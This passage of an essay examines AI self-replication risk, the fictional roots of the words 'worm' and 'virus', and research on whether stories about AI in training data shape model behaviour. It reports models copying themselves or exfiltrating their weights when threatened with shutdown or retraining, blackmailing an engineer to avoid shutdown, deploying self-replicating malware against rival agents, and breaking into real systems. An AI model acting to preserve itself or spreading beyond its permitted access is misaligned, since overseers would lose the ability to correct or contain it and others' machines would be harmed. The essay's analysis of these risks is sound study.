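Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems. Kimwolf also supports that view, because it shows that ordinary malware can already take over millions of television boxes. A criminal who wants those boxes has little need for an AI worm that takes days to double. Such a worm becomes worth the trouble when the easy devices run out, or when defenders find a fix that stops ordinary malware.

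Zhou and Freeman estimate roughly that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 at these tasks by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. But a model of that size won't fit on one television box, so it would have to organise a group of boxes to run each copy. In the first experiment, people did this by hand.

Models that fit on one cheap device are much less capable. Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter model on a small home computer with as much memory as a television box and let it control three devices. The model followed Saxton's rules at first, then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list and didn't exist. This was only one informal trial, but a model that makes this kind of error could just as easily report that it had copied itself when it hadn't.

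### Copying without being asked

The Toronto worm spread as its creators designed it to, and Palisade's agents broke into machines as instructed. In a different kind of experiment, researchers give a system a reason to copy itself and observe whether it does.

Researchers have often used a threat to give models a reason to copy themselves. The Fudan group tested 32 models, and 11 copied themselves under prompts such as one saying that the model was about to be killed. This suggests that some models can recognize replication as a response to a threat. But the researchers supplied the tools, the access and the threat, so the models had little to work out themselves. The other 21 models may have been unwilling or unable to copy themselves. A propensity test can distinguish between the two only if the researchers also directly ask the same model to copy itself.

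*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models under more ordinary pressures. The researchers gave the models access to a system that runs copies of programs across many machines, and set them realistic jobs such as spreading a heavy load between copies. More than half of the models tended to replicate more than the job required. Replication was part of the job, so this behaviour resembles a manager hiring too many people. It could waste a lot of money, and a limit on the number of copies would stop it. The result is still useful evidence, because excessive copying by a well-meaning agent seems much more likely in practice than a deliberate escape.

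Air and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that came closer to escape. In one, from 2024, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after reading that their developer would replace them. In the other, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Given an opportunity to copy its weights out, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, depending on the conditions, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

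The large gap between those rates shows that the tendency depended heavily on what the model had learned about its future. The low control rate is somewhat reassuring, as is the lack of spontaneous attempts in the AI Security Institute's tests, but neither result rules out a rare tendency. If testers see no attempts in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and a popular model handles millions of conversations a day. In nearly all of those conversations, the model has no way to reach its weights, which is a better protection than the low rate.

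In August 2026, Anthropic ran a test to find problems that arise when AI agents interact. Agents with conflicting goals deployed self-replicating malware without any threat of replacement, as SecurityWeek reported in *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. According to *Anthropic's AI agents started a virtual war. The chat logs are unhinged*, they used it against each other.

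Claude was not copying itself here, since malware that an agent releases need not contain any part of the agent. But such malware may be a more realistic danger than a model that copies itself. An agent whose work a rival keeps undoing has an obvious use for a program that restores itself, much as Brunner's rival programmers did. A small program also doesn't need the processors or huge files that make it hard for a model to spread. However, the test was designed to find misbehavior, so it can't show how often agents with real jobs would go this far.

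An agent can also cause harm outside a test unintentionally. In July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported that Claude models had broken into real systems during a security exercise. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. There was no report of copying, but if the exercise had been a replication test, an agent could have made real copies on other people's machines while believing it was following the rules.

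### Which limits have weakened

Sceptics raise four main objections: the targets were undefended, the agents had explicit instructions, the files were too large to move unnoticed, and no AI system has kept spreading in the wild. Some of these objections have weakened since May.

File size has become less of an obstacle. The 119 gigabytes that Palisade's agents moved would take more than two and a half hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second. An 8-billion-parameter model, the size used in Anthropic's worm test, takes up about 4 gigabytes when compressed and would take about five minutes. But smaller models are generally less capable, so a worm that is easy to move may be bad at its other tasks. The Toronto worm's division of labour is one way around this problem.

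AI models are also getting better at attacking harder targets. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported in October that GLM-5.3, the successor to the model in Anthropic's test, had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The security firm Irregular, which ran the tests, had not seen an openly available model do better. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once, and GLM-5.3 failed every attempt at the other ten. A model with this record would probably still struggle against a well-run company, but many networks are managed less carefully.

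The objection about instructions still applies to stories of AI systems escaping by choice, but it matters little to the danger of a deliberate release, since whoever releases a worm will tell it to spread. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne, so a person who released such an agent with orders to stop at some point couldn't rely on it to obey.

Sceptics' best argument is the absence of sustained spread, and laboratory results have done little to weaken it. Palisade's chain ran for less than three hours and the Toronto worm for about a week. Neither had to pay for its machines or survive a determined cleanup. The experiments have mostly measured how a copy starts. The size of an outbreak also depends on how long each copy lasts. Researchers could learn more about copies' survival by releasing a worm into a closed network with working defences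 and people trying to remove it, then counting how many new copies the average copy makes before they find it.

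## How fiction has influenced engineers and public fears

The Toronto researchers called their spreading AI program a worm, a word that computer scientists took from a novel. People often wrote down where they got a word, so its source is fairly easy to trace. It is harder to show that a story gave a programmer an idea or changed what the public fears.

### The novel in the Xerox paper

Shoch and Hupp quoted John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* twice in their 1982 paper on the Xerox worm, at the start and above the section on controlling a worm. In the second passage, someone tells an official that nothing "short of demolishing the net" will kill Haflinger's program. Shoch and Hupp found Brunner's idea provocative but "quite beyond our current capabilities".

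Their acknowledgements suggest that the experiments came before the name. They thank a colleague, S. Weyer, for pointing out the novel's relevance when they first tried programs that moved between machines. Stewart (2019), in *Happy birthday Morris worm*, also described a colleague making the connection after the work had begun, and thought he might have been that colleague. He recalled that Brunner visited the Xerox laboratory and talked about how he had anticipated such programs.

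Fiction seems to have given Shoch and Hupp a name for their program and a way to picture what could go wrong, but not the design. They listed several engineering precedents for their work, including Creeper. Before they called the program a worm, they compared the idea to the film *The Blob*. Their blob would spread into idle computers at night and shrink back in the morning as people returned to work. Another researcher called such programs "vampire programs". When Shoch and Hupp's worm crashed machines all over the building, they imagined workers chasing it from room to room, as in Brunner's novel.

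### Morris's tattered copy

A few days after the Morris worm spread in November 1988, Morris's mother told reporters that *The Shockwave Rider* was "one of the most tattered books" in his room. The Los Angeles Times phoned Brunner, who said the novel couldn't have taught Morris how to write a worm, but might have shown him that computers could either free people or help governments dominate them. Brunner compared his part to "a gunpowder trail". He thought anyone who reminded the authorities how fragile a computerised society was had done the public a service.

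Morris had certainly read the book, but that is weak evidence that it inspired the worm. He was refusing interviews and had not explained his aim. Unlike Haflinger's worm, which publishes government secrets, Morris's had no message, and nothing suggested that he meant it as a protest. He could also have learned about such programs at home, since his father was a computer security expert. According to Rosenberger and White in *When and how did the metaphor of the computer 'virus' arise?*, his father had helped create Core Wars, a game in which programs fight for control of a computer.

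Brunner had faced a similar question about an earlier novel, *The Sheep Look Up*, in which kidnappers demand water purifiers for poor Californians. When real kidnappers seized the heiress Patty Hearst and demanded food for the poor, people asked whether he had given the kidnappers the idea. He answered that "when it is steam engine time, somebody is bound to invent the steam engine." The same answer applies to network worms, since Thomas wrote Creeper four years before *The Shockwave Rider* appeared.

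### Whether "virus" came from fiction

Benford and Gerrold published stories about programs named VIRUS about a decade before Cohen's research made the word a technical term. Steven White, a research manager at IBM, mentions neither writer when he explains the technical use. White says that Cohen, then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, showed his idea to his adviser, Leonard Adleman, who pointed out that a biological virus also reproduces by using the resources of the cell it attacks.

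White's co-contributor Rob Rosenberger credits two 1970s novels with promoting the idea of replicating programs. They are *The Adolescence of P-1* and *The Shockwave Rider*, whose author, John Brunner, he calls Thomas. He does not name either of the works that had used the word "virus". A link from Benford or Gerrold to Cohen is therefore possible but undocumented. Adleman or Cohen could have read Gerrold's novel or heard the word from someone who had. They could also have thought of it independently, because the comparison with biology is obvious.

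An early antivirus product of the late 1980s was called Vaccine, like the cures in both stories, but the name may not have come from fiction. Anyone who calls a program a "virus" is likely to think of calling its cure a "vaccine".

The source of the name "Shai-Hulud" is much clearer. The attackers chose it themselves, and the first version of their worm posted stolen keys on GitHub under that name. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), the desert people call the sandworms Shai-Hulud. The sandworms do nothing that resembles an attack on software packages, so the attackers seem to have borrowed the name only for the pun on "worm".

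### What the stories prepared people for

When the ARPANET connected only a few dozen sites, Brunner described a worm that nobody could remove. Gerrold's characters debated disconnecting computers long before real administrators faced that choice in 1988. Readers of these novels had at least considered the problem before it became urgent.

The borrowed words were useful too. The single word "virus" conveys that a program spreads from host to host and that a machine can be reinfected after it is cleaned. White writes that the comparison also suggested a research programme at IBM, "a kind of immune system for cyberspace" that would find, analyse and remove new viruses automatically.

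But the comparison with disease can exaggerate the danger. Cohen (1984) asked readers to imagine a disease that infects everyone it reaches, causes no symptoms and then kills all its victims at the same moment. With a delay of a week, he wrote, it might spare only a few remote villages. The example illustrates well why a delay makes a virus more dangerous, but it is a poor guide to the damage because owners can restore an infected computer from a backup.

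Fiction also tends to leave out the ordinary parts of the problem. A novel needs conflict and an ending, which a villain, a sudden collapse or a program that becomes conscious can provide. Routine software updates offer little drama, yet Code Red and Slammer spread widely largely because organizations were slow to install patches. Backups and insurance rarely feature in these stories either, though the cost of an outbreak depends on them.

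Fiction has also dealt with the slow loss of work. Franklin (2000), in *Computers in Fiction*, found that stories about machines replacing people were commonplace by the 1930s. In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), only a small group of technical experts has meaningful work. Everyone else can join a huge army or the "Reeks and Wrecks", who pretend to do useless jobs. The novel's machines make people redundant without copying themselves. Stories about worms and unemployment have mostly developed separately, although "Autofac" and *Accelerando* combine self-reproduction with economics.

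Fiction can also influence what officials worry about. Dinello describes how *The Cobra Event* (1997), Richard Preston's novel about an engineered virus released in New York, frightened President Clinton, who said that the possibility of such an attack kept him awake. His fear may have been useful, since a danger without a precedent is easy to ignore. But officials have limited time and money, and a gripping plot is not evidence that one danger is more likely than another.

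### Fear as a business and as a metaphor

The cultural historian Jussi Parikka argues that fear of viruses also benefited the companies that sold protection. Around 1992, people knew of some 600 viruses for personal computers, but only 70 or 80 had turned up in real use, and most of the others were research specimens. Reports of hundreds of viruses still alarmed computer users, and a trade magazine compared viruses to Hitler's flying bombs because nobody knew where either would strike.

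That year there was a scare over Michelangelo, a virus programmed to destroy data on 6 March, the artist's birthday. Some forecasters predicted millions of infected computers, but the damage reported afterwards was far smaller. Sales of antivirus software rose, and customers could buy "Michelangelo Limited Edition" scanners. Some people suspected the industry of creating the virus, as the consultants in "The Scarred Man" create theirs. Parikka's argument holds even if this suspicion was false, because companies can profit from a fear they did nothing to create.

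He also calls capitalism viral, since it spreads into new places and turns even its own accidents into products. This claim is harder to assess because almost any growing business would fit the description. The narrower argument about sales is well supported, but it doesn't show that the danger was imaginary, since people need locks even though locksmiths profit from burglary. The argument does give buyers a reason to ask who produced an alarming figure and what that person sells.

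Parikka also describes an attempt to mock the fear of computer viruses. For the 2001 Venice Biennale, two groups of artists wrote a virus and sold its source code on T-shirts and CD-ROMs. They wanted to show that viruses depend partly on media coverage.

In a chapter called "Technology Is a Virus", Dinello reads the virus in science fiction as a symbol for technology in general. In this reading, people are technology's hosts. Each generation extends the machines and passes them on, while companies and armies help them spread. He finds the pattern in *The Matrix Reloaded*, where the program Agent Smith copies himself, and in *Terminator 3*, where the AI that attacks humanity turns out to be a virus rather than one large computer.

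This explains why such stories so often blame a corporation or a military laboratory. As an account of real technology, the metaphor has the same weakness as Butler's comparison of people with bees, because people can refuse a machine. It may also make real incidents sound worse than they were. Dinello wrongly writes that Slammer destroyed files.

### AI stories in training data

Language models are trained on huge collections of text, which include science fiction, discussions of it and research on AI risk. In 2025, the AI researcher Alex Turner warned that such writing might be self-fulfilling. A model trained on many accounts of deceitful AI systems may learn to associate AI with deceit, and then behave deceitfully when a prompt identifies it as an AI.

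Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training small models from scratch on different mixtures of text. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most writing about AI filtered out. Others received extra documents, written by language models, about AI systems behaving badly or well. These extra documents made up about 1% of the training text in most cases.

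The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered an acceptable action and a harmful one. The harmful action would, for example, help an AI gain power or avoid being shut down. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the rest were new. The table shows the share of harmful choices.

| Training text | Covered situations | New situations | Covered situations, after training as an assistant |
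|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Each question had two answers, so guessing would score 50%. Bad examples spread throughout training therefore had little effect at first, and after training as an assistant, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. Bad examples added at the end did much more harm, although they amounted to only about a tenth as much text, and some of the effect remained.

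The experiment is good evidence that writing about AI can affect a model's answers, but weaker evidence about the effect of novels. The filter removed factual writing along with fictional villains such as HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the extra documents included research papers and news articles as well as science fiction. The models were also far smaller than leading ones and only chose between written answers.

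Tice and colleagues tested fiction separately by adding a helpful AI companion to old books such as *Huckleberry Finn*. These stories reduced harmful choices much less than the targeted documents did. One reason may be that much of the text in fiction describes scenery and plot. The targeted documents also had an advantage because they described the same situations as many of the test questions.

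Stories had a clearer effect at Anthropic. In 2025, the company reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Claude's safety training had covered too few situations in which it could act by using tools, and that Claude treated such a situation as the start of a dramatic story. It then relied on what it had learned about AI from its original training text, "most likely" through science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

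Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about AI systems behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

This shows that good examples can reduce blackmail, but it doesn't prove that bad stories caused it, since a remedy can work without addressing the cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reported the hypothesis as a finding. A direct test would remove only the science fiction from a model's training text.

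Stories that aren't about AI might also influence AI models. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on 6,000 stories about human characters and found that the models took on the characters' traits. Characters who resembled the AI assistant had more influence, so a story about a dismissive human helper could affect a model more than a story about a killer robot.

None of these three studies measured whether stories make a model more likely to copy itself. Anthropic's scenarios tested for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Tice and colleagues combined many kinds of bad behaviour into a single score. In one of their examples of good behaviour, an AI that has already copied itself to outside servers refuses an offer of computing power from a foreign government. A model trained on that document could learn to turn down such offers without learning that the AI shouldn't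 have copied itself.

The closest evidence is the earlier experiment in which Claude 3 Opus often copied its weights out after training on documents about its own retraining. Text can therefore make a model more likely to copy itself, but those documents described what would happen to Claude, which makes them very different from a novel about P-1.
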